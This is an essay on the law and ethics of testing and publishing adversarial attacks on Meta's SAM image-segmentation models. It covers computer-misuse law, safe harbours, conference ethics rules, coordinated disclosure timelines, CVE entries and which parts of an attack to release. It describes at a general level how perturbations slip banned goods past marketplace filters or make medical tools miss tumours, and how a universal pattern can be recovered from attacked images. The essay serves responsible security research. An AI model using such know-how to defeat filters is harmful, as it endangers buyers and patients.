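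The marketplace filter from earlier is harder to test. Posting pictures of harmless things won't show the researcher whether the filter misses banned goods, and if she posts pictures of banned goods, real buyers may see an illegal offer. She should ask the marketplace for a test account whose listings nobody else can see. She should also agree with the company on how many pictures she will upload, since thousands of automated uploads cost it money and may slow the service for everyone else.

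### When testing becomes a crime

A researcher who tests an attack inside someone else's system, such as a hospital's scan archive, needs the owner's permission, preferably in writing and listing the computers, dates and images involved. Without it, she may commit a crime even if she does no damage.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. The ruling makes it harder to argue that a researcher commits a federal crime merely by breaking a website's terms.

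In the European Union, Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to criminalise certain acts, including intentionally defeating a security measure to access a system without the right to do so, at least when the case isn't minor. According to its introduction, the directive doesn't impose criminal liability on people whom a company has assigned to test its security. Uninvited researchers have to rely on national law, which varies.

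The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers any knowingly unauthorised access to a program or data, even if the person doesn't defeat a security measure. Parliament passed it without a defence for good-faith research. Prosecutors can decline to bring a case that isn't in the public interest, but a researcher can't know beforehand whether they will.

These laws fit an adversarial image awkwardly, because a seller who uploads one to a marketplace uses the ordinary upload form and doesn't break into anything. Offences that concern interference are more relevant. The American act forbids knowingly sending information and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation, where "damage" includes impairing the integrity of data or a program. A prosecutor could argue that the image impairs the filter. The defence could answer that the filter ran as written and got the answer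 wrong.

The British act is easier to extend to this conduct, since it covers unauthorised acts intended to impair the operation of a program or the reliability of data. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager flooded his former employer with emails. He argued that anyone with an email server consents to receiving email, but the High Court held that this consent did not extend to messages sent to disrupt the system. By analogy, a marketplace that invites photographs may not have consented to ones designed to defeat its filter. A researcher testing without permission is in a similar legal position to the seller, though her motive is better. The EU directive requires interference to hinder a system seriously, and failing to detect one kettle would not meet that threshold.

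### Protection for testing and for publishing

Since 2022, US Justice Department guidelines have advised federal prosecutors applying the computer-fraud act that "good-faith security research should not be charged" (quoted in Longpre et al.). Under the department's definition, researchers must access the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety. The guidelines don't stop a state from prosecuting or a company from suing.

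Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to give researchers some protection by making two promises. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts. To keep people who act in bad faith from claiming the same protection, a company could let universities or non-profit organisations decide who gets a research account, or suspend accounts as usual but offer a transparent appeal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such a safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

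In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organisations with outside security testers, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research that organisations can adopt. Its chief legal and policy officer told the news site CyberScoop that the framework builds on the Justice Department's policy. HackerOne had earlier pressed the department to explain how that policy applies to AI. HackerOne's documentation describes a safe harbour as a statement that researchers won't face legal action "from that organization", so a marketplace's promise wouldn't bind Meta, the marketplace's customers or the police.

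A safe harbour gives almost no extra protection to someone attacking a downloaded copy of SAM, because they have no account to lose and don't access anyone else's computer. It would help someone testing a product built on SAM3, but the company that runs the product would have to offer it.

Protection for testing also doesn't automatically cover what a researcher publishes afterwards. In Britain it is an offence to supply an "article", which includes electronic data such as a finished universal pattern, believing that it is likely to be used to commit a computer-misuse offence. If a court decided that blinding a marketplace's filter was computer misuse, someone who posted the pattern expecting sellers to use it could be at risk, even if she had computed it lawfully at home. The EU directive is narrower, covering programs designed or adapted primarily for an offence, and only when the supplier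 intends someone to commit one. The American act's closest equivalent deals with trafficking in passwords and similar information. A paper that explains why SAM3 fails is much less likely to fall under any of these laws than a ready-made file.

Belgian law explicitly separates testing from publishing. Since 2023 it has protected researchers who look for flaws without the owner's permission, provided they meet certain conditions. One condition is that they don't publish the flaw without the national cybersecurity centre's agreement.

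### Roads and patients

Putting a printed patch on a road sign doesn't involve accessing anyone's computer, so computer-misuse law may not apply, but other laws do. In England and Wales, for example, it is a crime to interfere with traffic equipment without lawful authority or reasonable cause when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Drivers who pass the sign can't consent or withdraw, and even a researcher who only wants a photograph can't control which cars go by. Researchers should run the test on a closed track with a safety driver, or in a simulator.

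A hospital researcher can usually avoid endangering patients by attacking copies of old scans on a computer that isn't used for diagnosis or treatment. She still needs permission to use the scans, and perhaps an ethics board's approval. Probably no question about SAM would justify attacking a scan that doctors are using to diagnose or treat a patient.

Papers on even much tamer tests leave out a lot about the people involved. In *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) examined seven papers on patches, caps, T-shirts and eyewear that hide people from detection or facial recognition. None discussed consent procedures or formal ethical approval. Only one, which involved shining infrared light at someone's face, discussed harm to participants. Its authors explained that they had recruited few volunteers because of possible medical risks.

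Six of the seven papers reported tests on a total of 25 people, and the seventh didn't give a number. Four of the papers reported nothing about participants' age, sex or race. When Albert et al. asked for details, they learned that researchers had often tested the attacks on themselves, friends or colleagues.

Such small tests can endanger people who rely on the results. If a T-shirt hides all five people who try it on, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, because a shirt with that failure rate would pass all five tests about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The rate could be even higher if the five are not typical of everyone who might wear it. Advocates had approached several of the paper's authors about using such attacks in dangerous real situations. Someone who wears the shirt to a protest and is detected could go to prison.

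Albert and colleagues therefore want more physical testing, with more varied participants and proper oversight. They acknowledge that such testing could also make the attacks more useful to people evading legitimate law enforcement.

### What ethics boards miss

Universities' ethics boards, called institutional review boards in the United States, exist to protect people who take part in research. An attack on SAM that uses public photographs usually has no participants as the boards define them, so researchers don't submit it for review. Albert and colleagues note that machine learning on existing public data often goes unreviewed because the work is so abstract that its connection to people is hard to see. When boards do review research on large datasets, they tend to focus on privacy.

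A universal pattern's main danger is harm to people outside the study, rather than loss of privacy. For example, somebody could use it to get dangerous goods past a filter, which would put buyers at risk. Under American federal rules, review boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained among the risks they assess. A board could therefore properly approve the DarkSAM experiments without considering whether anyone should publish the results.

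Whether a review board approved the research behind an attack paper is poor evidence of whether the work was ethical. The computer-security conference ACM CCS tells authors in its 2026 template that a board's approval is "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient" to show ethical conduct.

Security researchers often turn instead to the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts principles from medical and behavioural research to computing:

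- **Respect for persons** means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, and protecting those who can't. A researcher who posts attacked listings on a marketplace should think about the buyers as well as the company.
- **Beneficence** means working out who could benefit or be harmed, then reducing the harm.
- **Justice** concerns who carries the burden. It would be unfair to test every attack on small firms because they are the least likely to notice.
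- **Respect for law and public interest** includes obeying the law and being open about methods and results.

The report asks researchers to consider everyone their work could affect, which makes it more useful here than a rule that covers only participants. However, it doesn't rank its principles, and openness about methods can conflict with reducing harm. The report is now archived, and the field has no universally accepted replacement.

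### What conferences require

Peer reviewers are often the first outsiders asked to judge the ethics of an attack paper. Three leading conferences ask for different things in their current published rules.

NeurIPS (2026) requires every paper to include a checklist, but not a separate section on broader impacts. Under its code of ethics, people who expose a flaw in a system should follow the owner's disclosure procedures. CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, comes closest to requiring a defence with every attack. Its 2026 guidelines list a new adversarial attack as an example of work that could help malicious people, and say that for such work "defences and other mitigation strategies would be expected".

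USENIX Security has recently relaxed its rule on ethics sections. It made them mandatory for 2025 and reportedly rejected more than a fifth of the papers in the first round, mainly for leaving them out. For 2026, USENIX (2025) still threatened to reject papers without reading them if they had no ethics section. But USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), which covers the 2027 conference, only strongly encourages authors to include one.

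| | NeurIPS 2026 | CVPR 2026 | USENIX Security 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement | Checklist required | Discussion expected if significant harm is possible | Appendix strongly encouraged |
| Harmful files | Safeguards for models at high risk of misuse | Restricted release suggested as one way to reduce harm | May stay private if the authors explain why |
| Who checks | Reviewers flag papers, then ethics reviewers comment | Reviewers flag papers, then an ethics committee advises | Reviewers assess every paper's ethics |
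| Who can reject on ethical grounds | Program chairs, in extreme cases | Program chairs, in exceptional cases | Co-chairs and program committee |

NeurIPS reviewers can also reject a paper over ethics without the program chairs stepping in. The conference's scoring guide gives unaddressed ethical considerations as an example of what earns the lowest score. After publication, the organisers can withdraw a paper's published status for breaking the code of ethics. But NeurIPS tells reviewers that an author's "no" to a checklist question is typically not grounds for rejection, so that authors aren't penalised for being honest.

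Some of the rules are hard to apply to a SAM attack. NeurIPS prohibits circulating work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Taken literally, this could exclude any attack that helps a seller of banned goods, and much of security research. NeurIPS also tells researchers to follow the system owner's procedures, which is clear for a company's website but less clear for a model running on thousands of strangers' computers. CVPR's expectation of a defence has the drawbacks described earlier, although its wording also allows other ways to reduce harm, such as restricting who can download the files.

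Conferences also press authors to publish what others need to reproduce their results, which can conflict with preventing misuse. USENIX handles this conflict best. It normally makes acceptance conditional on releasing code and data, but it accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason to keep something private and asks authors to show the withheld material to reviewers in confidence where possible. A team could therefore let reviewers check that a universal pattern works without publishing it.

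Enforcement depends heavily on what authors disclose. If a team tested its attack on a live marketplace and left this out of the paper, reviewers would have no way to know. All three conferences let authors post their papers online before or during review, so an attack can be public for months before an ethics reviewer sees it. If the program chairs then reject the paper, people who have already downloaded the attack pattern can still use it.

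## Whom should researchers notify, and how long should they wait?

NeurIPS tells researchers to follow disclosure procedures that come from software security and assume the system's owner can fix the flaw. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that the AI field has no structured process of its own and mostly handles reports of flaws case by case.

The standard procedure in software is coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before making it public. Suppose a researcher discovers that a photo-editing website lets strangers open other people's private albums:

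1. She privately sends the company a report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The company confirms that the flaw is real and works out which of its products have it.
3. Its engineers write and test a remedy.
4. She and the company agree on a publication date.
5. The company installs the remedy, and she publishes her findings.

The wait between notifying the company and publishing the paper is called an embargo. It works well here because the company controls the website and closes the albums before an attacker can read her paper.

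The first two steps are easy for an attack on SAM3, since Meta can run the attack on its own copy and see the masks disappear. The remedy is harder, because old copies would stay in use even if Meta released a better model, and Meta doesn't know who runs many of them. A large share of those copies will still be vulnerable when the attack is published, whatever date the researchers agree on.

The method is also harder to keep secret when so many people need to know about it. If each person told has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, telling 5 people carries about a 10 per cent risk of a leak, and telling 50 carries about 64 per cent. Researchers can limit this risk by giving the working attack only to a few people who will test it, and sending everyone else a plain warning not to trust an empty result.

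### Who can do something about it?

| Recipient | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Test the next model against the attack, put a warning on the download page, write to people who requested SAM3 | Can't change old copies |
| Maintainers of derived models, such as HQ-SAM | Test and retrain their own version, tell their users | Often have little time or money |
| Makers of labelling or medical tools | Change what happens after an empty result, contact customers by name | Researchers may not know that they use SAM |
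| Model-hosting sites, such as Hugging Face | Show a warning to new downloaders | Can't reach copies passed on elsewhere |
| A coordinator, such as CERT/CC | Find and contact several affected companies, publish a notice | Can't make anyone act |

Companies that build tools on Meta's model can usually reduce the danger sooner than Meta can, though Meta is the obvious one to notify first. A company that sells screening software can tell hospitals within a week to have a doctor read the scans that the model clears. Meta might need months to train a better model, and the hospitals would then have to wait for the software company to adopt it.

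Users are difficult to reach directly. Anyone can read Hugging Face's discussion board for SAM3, but many of its threads are requests for access or complaints that something doesn't run, so a warning posted there could easily be overlooked.

Small teams need a short report with specific changes to make. The *Participation Guidelines* of Huntr, a bounty service for open-source AI software, note that maintainers are often volunteers working alone or in small groups, and that Huntr has a responsibility not to overwhelm them with poor reports. The problem has grown, and Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes software developers struggling with a flood of reports, some completely wrong. A maintainer who receives a 15-page paper with no advice may reasonably put it aside.

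CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, is most useful when a flaw affects several companies or when a company doesn't reply. Spring and Householder (2021), two of its staff, observed in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that academics knew the flaws in machine-learning algorithms well but had no clear way of communicating with the people who run the systems. Five years later, their colleague Lauren McIlvenny said in *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people who find a flaw in one AI system don't usually check whether other companies' products share it. They often report it to only one company, and the others never hear about it. This is a danger with SAM, because many adapted models keep its image encoder.

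The reporting channels don't help much. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 of them. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, only 3 channels allowed anonymous reports, and 8 coordinated with other organisations. Recipients said they needed to know whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, but only two forms included that question.

The group's remedy is a single form that produces a standard report and can send it to several recipients at once, including CERT/CC and Hugging Face. Following a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, the form accepts any kind of flaw, so researchers don't have to decide first whether a perturbation counts as a security problem. Longpre and colleagues consulted one person at Meta but name only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as collaborating developers, so someone reporting a flaw in SAM3 should also contact Meta directly.

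### Would Meta accept the report?

Meta runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Its front page lists "Meta AI" and "Open source" among the technologies it covers. In its instructions for SAM2 contributors, Meta tells people to send security bugs to the programme instead of posting them publicly. A programming error in SAM2 that let a malicious file take over a computer would clearly belong there.

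It is doubtful that an adversarial perturbation would qualify for Meta's bug bounty program. Meta opened its generative AI features to bounty hunters in 2023, and *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) says that the company now welcomes reports of serious privacy or security flaws in its language models, such as ways to extract training data. The program's detailed scope repeats this and doesn't mention segmentation models or altered images. Every report must identify a flaw that creates a security or privacy risk, and Meta decides what qualifies. A missing mask in a video-effects app probably wouldn't qualify, but a perturbation that stopped Meta's own software from pixelating faces would have a better chance. Meta invites people who are unsure to ask first, and researchers should, because a refusal would at least show that Meta isn't preparing a fix that publication could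 make less effective.

Few companies have a clear position on reports of adversarial examples. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Five policies mentioned adversarial examples, of which four accepted reports of them and one refused.

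When companies excluded an AI flaw of any kind, they most often said that it had no demonstrable security impact or that the model was behaving as expected. An older version of OpenAI's bounty rules excluded model safety issues because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The same is true of SAM's weakness. That is a fair reason not to pay a bounty, but the company should still read the report because it could warn its customers.

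Microsoft lists "input perturbation" as a type of vulnerability and gives the example of an altered image that a classifier mislabels. It bases severity on what the attacker gains, and rates an attack most serious if it lets the attacker steal another user's data or act on that user's behalf without the user doing anything. Researchers can also describe what an attacker gains when they notify other organisations. A marketplace will pay more attention to "a seller can get banned goods past your filter" than to a fall in mIoU.

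### Can a SAM attack get a CVE number?

A CVE entry is a public record of a known flaw in a particular product, with its own number. Companies use these numbers to check whether software they run needs attention. According to the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0*, the organisations that assign the numbers include software makers, coordinators, researchers and bounty providers.

Attacks on machine-learning models have rarely received a CVE number. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) identified only one entry for a flaw in a model as of September 2022, a way to evade a spam filter by first copying it. Cattell and colleagues counted two machine-learning entries. They also describe a flaw in Cylance's malware detector. CERT/CC issued a public note about it, but nobody assigned it a CVE number. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted entries from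 2021 to 2025 into three groups, one of them "Adversarial AI", which suggests that some such attacks now receive CVE numbers.

NVIDIA argues that entries should usually describe the application or the software that loads the model, not the weights. On this view, a model that misreads an altered image is only doing what its training made it do, and the fault lies with an application that doesn't guard against such images. The marketplace's filter would then get an entry and SAM3 would not. NVIDIA sells AI hardware and software, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is partly right, because the same weights are harmless in a photo editor and risky in an unattended filter.

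Still, a CVE entry for the weights could alert a firm that didn't know it needed a safeguard. Spring and Householder imagined giving CVE numbers to machine-learning flaws and thought this might connect researchers with the people who run the systems. But nearly every image model can be fooled in this way. If each one had an entry and none had a corrected version to install, firms would soon ignore the entries. A notice from CERT/CC explaining which uses are unsafe would probably help more than a CVE entry.

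### What earlier researchers did

Tramèr and colleagues notified the researchers behind all thirteen defences they broke. They described this as being in the spirit of responsible disclosure, though its main use was to let the people who knew each defence best look for mistakes.

Advance notice helped the Glaze team strengthen its tool, but it can achieve little. Piao and colleagues report that Boucher and co-workers told several companies one invisible character could disrupt their commercial language models. The companies hardly responded, and most didn't fix the problem at the time.

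Other researchers treat the paper itself as the disclosure. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found short phrases that make some language models lose information from earlier in their input. They argue in their ethics section that "responsible disclosure through peer-reviewed publication, rather than obscurity" serves the community better, because withholding the findings would leave people unaware of a threat that attackers could discover independently. They don't mention there notifying AI21 Labs or NVIDIA, whose models they also tested, but they ask anyone who finds further flaws using their tools to follow coordinated disclosure.

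Going straight to publication has some merit when the weights are open. A private report may help only its recipient, while a paper reaches large and small users on the same day. Peer reviewers may also catch a false claim before it alarms anyone. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the question of whether people should presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure. That presumption would make private disclosure of new flaws unnecessary, and it now seems correct for SAM, after at least eleven published attacks.

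Coordinated disclosure is meant to give defenders a head start, but a paper reaches attackers and defenders at the same time. Peer reviewers can't provide that head start, because they don't run the hospital's software. Le Mercier and colleagues are also wrong to present obscurity as the alternative to publishing, since they could have written to the companies first and published the same paper afterwards. A company that knows only that models are fragile in general won't know that its own product fails, or which of its customers are at risk.

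Researchers should notify anyone they can identify who might act on the warning. This need not delay the paper, because peer review often takes months. If they write to the company on the day they submit the paper, and keep it offline during review, most or all of the embargo will have passed before the conference decides whether to accept it.

### How long should the wait be?

In the *Terms & conditions* for its bounty programme, Meta asks researchers for "reasonable time to investigate and mitigate an issue" before publication, but sets no fixed period. When Meta finds flaws in other people's software, its policy is to start with 90 days and allow more in some cases.

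Ninety days is a sensible default for software, but no single waiting period suits every attack on SAM. A delay is justified only if someone will act during it, because otherwise the people at risk just learn about the danger later.

Suppose a company sells 60 hospitals a screening tool built on an adapted SAM. The tool accepts images from outside clinics and closes a case automatically if the model finds nothing. Researchers testing their own copy of the tool discover that a new attack makes it miss tumours.

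| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The researchers send the company the attack, an example scan and a proposed publication date of day 90 |
| 7 | If nobody has replied, they bring in CERT/CC |
| 14 | The company confirms the flaw and tells hospitals to have a doctor read every scan that the model clears |
| 14 to 56 | The hospitals change their procedures, ten each week |
| 56 to 90 | The company retrains the model and tests it against recomputed attacks |
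| 90 | The researchers publish |

If the researchers published on day 28, 40 hospitals would still be closing cases automatically, but by day 56 none would be. Only the retraining justifies waiting the last 34 days. If the company has no plan to retrain, the researchers should publish on day 56, because other companies may sell tools with the same weakness and their customers have not yet been warned.

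If the company asks for more time, the researchers should agree only if it names a specific step and a date, such as a regulator's decision on the new model due on day 110. Saying that it is still looking into the matter isn't enough. If the company never replies, the researchers and CERT/CC can warn the hospitals without revealing the method, then publish once the hospitals have had time to respond. If someone starts using the attack on patients' scans, the hospitals need a warning that day, regardless of the schedule.

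Now suppose that a different team has a universal pattern that lowers SAM3's score by two points more than UCD did.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The researchers send a draft to Meta and to the UCD team, with a paragraph of advice for people who run SAM3 |
| 14 | They correct any mistakes and publish |

A 90-day embargo would achieve nothing here, because the precautions against the new pattern are the same as those against UCD. Two weeks is enough for the recipients to spot an error. If Meta replies that a new version is due in five weeks and that it will test the model against the pattern before release, waiting five weeks is reasonable. The researchers should also reconsider the wait if the new pattern differs from UCD in a way that matters more than its small gain in score, such as by getting past a safeguard firms have already installed.

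### What the law requires

A researcher who computes an attack on her own copy of SAM generally has no legal duty to report it. Reporting duties fall on companies, and most apply only after someone has exploited a flaw or been harmed.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. The manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national incident-response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Researchers may report flaws voluntarily.

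A company that sells a photo editor built on SAM3 is therefore covered, but a published attack that nobody has used doesn't trigger the duty. A marketplace that runs SAM3 on its own servers to check listings probably isn't covered, because it doesn't sell SAM3 as a product. It is less clear whether Meta is covered. The Act largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but SAM3's licence restricts some uses and may not qualify as open source. It is also unclear whether regulators would treat a perturbed image as exploitation of a flaw in the product. From December 2027 manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy, which should give researchers a contact at companies that now have none.

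Medical devices are outside the Cyber Resilience Act because they have their own rules. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and any corrective action taken to prevent them. In the first timeline, the laboratory attack might not count as an incident, but the company's instruction to the hospitals on day 14 could well count as corrective action. The company should therefore contact the regulator before sending the instruction.

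Longpre and colleagues also mention Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now companies are more likely to have to report an attack under the older product rules.

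## Which parts of an attack should be released?

After researchers have notified the people who can act, they must decide what to put online. They could announce that SAM3 fails, explain how to make it fail, post the program that computes the perturbation, post a finished perturbation, or post a tool that alters pictures to get past one company's filter. People call all of these "publishing an attack", but the tool would help a seller of banned goods far more than the announcement would.

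### What four SAM papers disclose

The table shows what the researchers behind four universal attacks reported about release and risk.

| | DarkSAM (2024) | UAP-SAM2 (2025) | UCD (August 2026) | AdvPCS (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public code | Announced | Announced | No link | Announced |
| Stated risks | One sentence on security risks, especially in medicine | Mentions driving and medicine, but not misuse | None, and no ethics section | One sentence on security risks and potential misuse |
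| Defence tests | Contrast and brightness | Pruning, spatter and saturation | Four phrasings, retrained output head, video filter | Pruning, spatter and saturation |
| Notice to Meta | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Overlapping teams led by Ziqi Zhou wrote three of the four papers, so the table shows the habits of only two groups. In all three, the abstract links to the code, and the only comment on risk or safety-critical uses is at the end of the conclusion. NeurIPS requires authors to submit a checklist, but the UAP-SAM2 preprint doesn't include it, so the table omits any answers about misuse that Zhou and colleagues gave in the checklist.

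Researchers can write to a company without mentioning it in their paper, so the last row doesn't show that Meta was never contacted. The first row should also be read with caution, because an announced address may not lead to a working program.

Judging from the table, mentioning risks also seems to be poor evidence that an attack was published with care. Wang and colleagues' UCD paper mentions no risks, yet it gives developers the most useful information about defences. Zhou and colleagues' AdvPCS paper acknowledges potential misuse but doesn't tell people who run SAM3 what to do about it.

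### Two surveys of neighbouring fields

Nobody seems to have surveyed how papers on attacking image models handle ethics, but two groups have surveyed related research. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacking and defending language models. They looked for a discussion of ethics first in a dedicated section, then in places such as the conclusion and introduction, and finally by searching the text for "ethic". They looked for discussion of misuse and coordinated disclosure in much the same way. They also followed each link to code and recorded whether it led to a program, an empty page or nothing.

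A review of 80 papers found no discussion of ethics in 41 of them (51 per cent) and no usable code for 36 per cent. Only 37 per cent mentioned misuse, and none reported coordinated disclosure.

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) studied 54 papers presenting AI agents that break into computer systems on their own. They scored each paper on eleven points drawn from the Menlo Report and security conferences' rules, usually marking a point as explicit, partial or absent. Happe coded the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. They had two language models code the papers separately, then reviewed every disagreement themselves.

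They found that in 57 per cent of the papers, the authors acknowledged dual use, meaning that attackers could use the agent too. Only 15 per cent reported a concrete countermeasure, which could be disclosing a flaw to those responsible, restricting access to the code for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to AI agents. Counting general advice about securing a network would raise the figure only to about a third. By contrast, 91 per cent described precautions that protected the experiment, such as running the agent in an isolated network.

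The two surveys treat public code in nearly opposite ways. Lent and colleagues consider missing code a failing, because defenders need it to test their systems. Happe and Cito count withholding code for security reasons as a countermeasure, and warn that attackers can use whatever is public. DarkSAM's announced code would therefore count in its favour with Lent and colleagues but against it with Happe and Cito.

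Happe and Cito found that 70 per cent of the papers that released code or attack prompts recognised dual use, compared with 44 per cent of the rest, so releasing code isn't necessarily careless. Code may also be withheld for reasons other than security. Only 7 per cent of all the papers restricted or withheld code for stated security reasons, while 43 per cent didn't mention whether it was available. UCD would fall into the second group, since Wang and colleagues don't explain why the link to the code is missing.

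Both surveys are indirect evidence about vision research. Neither was designed to cover papers on image models, whose authors may have different habits. Both also record what authors wrote, not what they did, and Happe and Cito describe an absent statement as "a reporting gap, not an accusation". Many papers in the sample of Lent and colleagues attack older language models with public weights, which makes them a fairly close comparison with SAM. The hacking agents are a worse comparison because users can point them at new targets and improve them by connecting a better language model, whereas a SAM pattern doesn't improve and may stop working when its target switches to another model.

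### The finding

The least researchers can release is the finding, for example that a faint change to an image cuts SAM3's precision by two thirds. An attacker then learns that the attack is worth trying but still has to do almost all of the work. The marketplace gets most of what it needs to protect itself, including a reason to add human checks.

For that purpose, the finding has to include the details that affect users: the versions tested, the kinds of prompt, the perturbation budget, the scores before and after the attack, and the defences that failed. A seller could not learn from any of them how to compute a pattern.

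However, a finding published without the attack program is hard to check. If a team exaggerates, a wildlife project might needlessly abandon a useful model. The team could let an independent group rerun the attack in private and publish the result under the group's own name. That would give readers some assurance without releasing the program to everyone, though they would still have to trust the independent group.

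### The method

A paper normally explains the attack in equations and a summary of the steps. In the DarkSAM paper, Zhou and colleagues also list their settings and the effect of changing them. The results hardly changed when they varied one setting from 1 to 1,000, so someone rebuilding the attack doesn't have to get every detail right.

Turning the description into a working program still takes skill. A graduate student who has attacked other models might need a week or two, while most people who sell banned goods couldn't do it. These are guesses, because the papers don't report how long the programs took to write.

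Coding assistants are probably making it easier to rebuild an attack from a paper, since they can turn equations into a program and then fix the errors. Happe and Cito recommend that authors discuss how future AI models would change the risks of their work. Only two of the 54 papers they reviewed acknowledged that better models would make the agent easier to abuse. Researchers who publish an attack on SAM should likewise assume that rebuilding it will get easier, and that withholding the code will therefore protect people less each year.

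Defenders need the method to understand why the model fails. For example, a developer who knows that UCD relies most on distorting the image features can see why retraining only the last stages of SAM3 is unlikely to work. Defenders also need the method to recompute the attack against a new defence, a test that many earlier defences failed.

Researchers could describe the method but leave out a crucial setting. This would delay a skilled attacker by a few days while he tried different values. It would delay honest researchers just as long, and if their replication failed, they might never know whether the claim was false or they had guessed the wrong value. Leaving out details makes sense only if they are hard to rediscover and nobody needs them to test a defence.

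### The code

Working code cuts the time a graduate student needs to get the attack running from a week or two to perhaps an afternoon. More importantly, it makes the attack available to people who can install and run a program but couldn't have written it.

The cost of hardware keeps few attackers out. Zhou and colleagues computed DarkSAM's patterns on a server with two Nvidia RTX 3090s, which are consumer graphics cards, using 100 images for each pattern. The attack may run on less hardware. UAP-SAM2 and AdvPCS each used two data-centre cards, which an attacker would probably rent.

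Public code is most valuable when results conflict. If both SAM3 teams released their adapted versions of UAP-SAM2, another group could run both and find out why one did so much more damage. With the UCD code, that group could also run the search against the retrained model for longer to find out whether retraining protects it at all.

Lent and colleagues argue that withholding code mainly hurts defenders, because attackers will always make time to rebuild an attack while defenders are too busy. They cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, according to which attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure. But that figure covers only flaws that attackers cared enough about to exploit widely, and there is no sign that they care as much about SAM. The argument holds for a determined specialist, but not for a seller who would use an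 existing program and wouldn't spend two weeks writing one.

Researchers can also release the code in parts. Evaluation code loads the test images, runs SAM3 and calculates the score, and it can be public from the first day because it doesn't compute a perturbation. Releasing it would let other groups check whether two papers measured the same thing. Code for a defence is nearly as safe to release. The only difficult decision is whether to release the program that computes the attack.

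### The finished pattern

Anyone can use a finished universal pattern without technical skill. Suppose 1,000 sellers want to get banned goods past a filter. Perhaps 5 of them could rebuild the attack from the paper, 50 could run the code, and all 1,000 could add a finished pattern to a photograph. If the code is public, withholding the pattern stops the other 950 only until one of the 50 generates a pattern and posts or sells it.

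The same applies to DarkSAM. If its code works as announced, withholding a pattern stops only people who can't run or rebuild the code, and even they can get a pattern from someone who can. A team that wants to keep finished patterns from spreading must therefore restrict the code too.

Other researchers who have the code gain little from the pattern, because they can compute one themselves. The pattern is more useful to a small firm with no specialists, which could add it to 20 of its own test pictures and see whether its filter fails. But the researchers who developed the attack can send the pattern to that firm, or run the test for it, without publishing the pattern.

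The one good argument for posting the exact pattern is that marketplaces could search uploads for it, but this helps only marketplaces that install the check. Smaller firms that never hear of the paper would face all 1,000 sellers with no protection.

Withholding the pattern also means withholding full-quality attacked images. If a pixel's red value is 120 in the original photograph and 127 in the attacked copy, the pattern adds 7 at that point. Anyone with both pictures can repeat this subtraction for every pixel and recover almost the whole pattern. The test photographs usually come from public datasets, so the originals are easy to find. Small or heavily compressed copies of the attacked images are safer to publish, as are pictures of the masks the model produces from them.

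People who want to protect their own photographs lose little if researchers withhold a universal pattern. Someone could add the pattern to a holiday photograph to stop a stranger from cutting her out of it, but if the pattern is public, the stranger can download it and subtract it. A program that computes a new perturbation for each picture, such as the one Lu and colleagues released, would protect her better, so restricting that kind of code would do her more harm.

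### A tool for one product

Finally, researchers might build a tool that targets a specific product. It could resize a seller's photograph to the marketplace's dimensions, add a perturbation that survives the site's compression, and retry whenever the filter detects the item. It would solve the practical problems that make the published attacks hard to use, including some that an attacker with only the code might never solve.

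Other researchers can learn very little from it that they can't learn from the method and results. But the marketplace can use it to reproduce the failure and test a remedy, so the team should give it only to the marketplace.

The decision is hard when a company denies the problem. Posting the tool would prove that the problem exists, but the harm would fall on buyers of dangerous goods. The researchers can instead show the tool to a coordinator or a regulator, who can confirm publicly that it works. If the tool protects people from the product (by stopping a particular editing app from cutting them out of photographs, for example), the company's denial favours release, because the tool's users are the people at risk.

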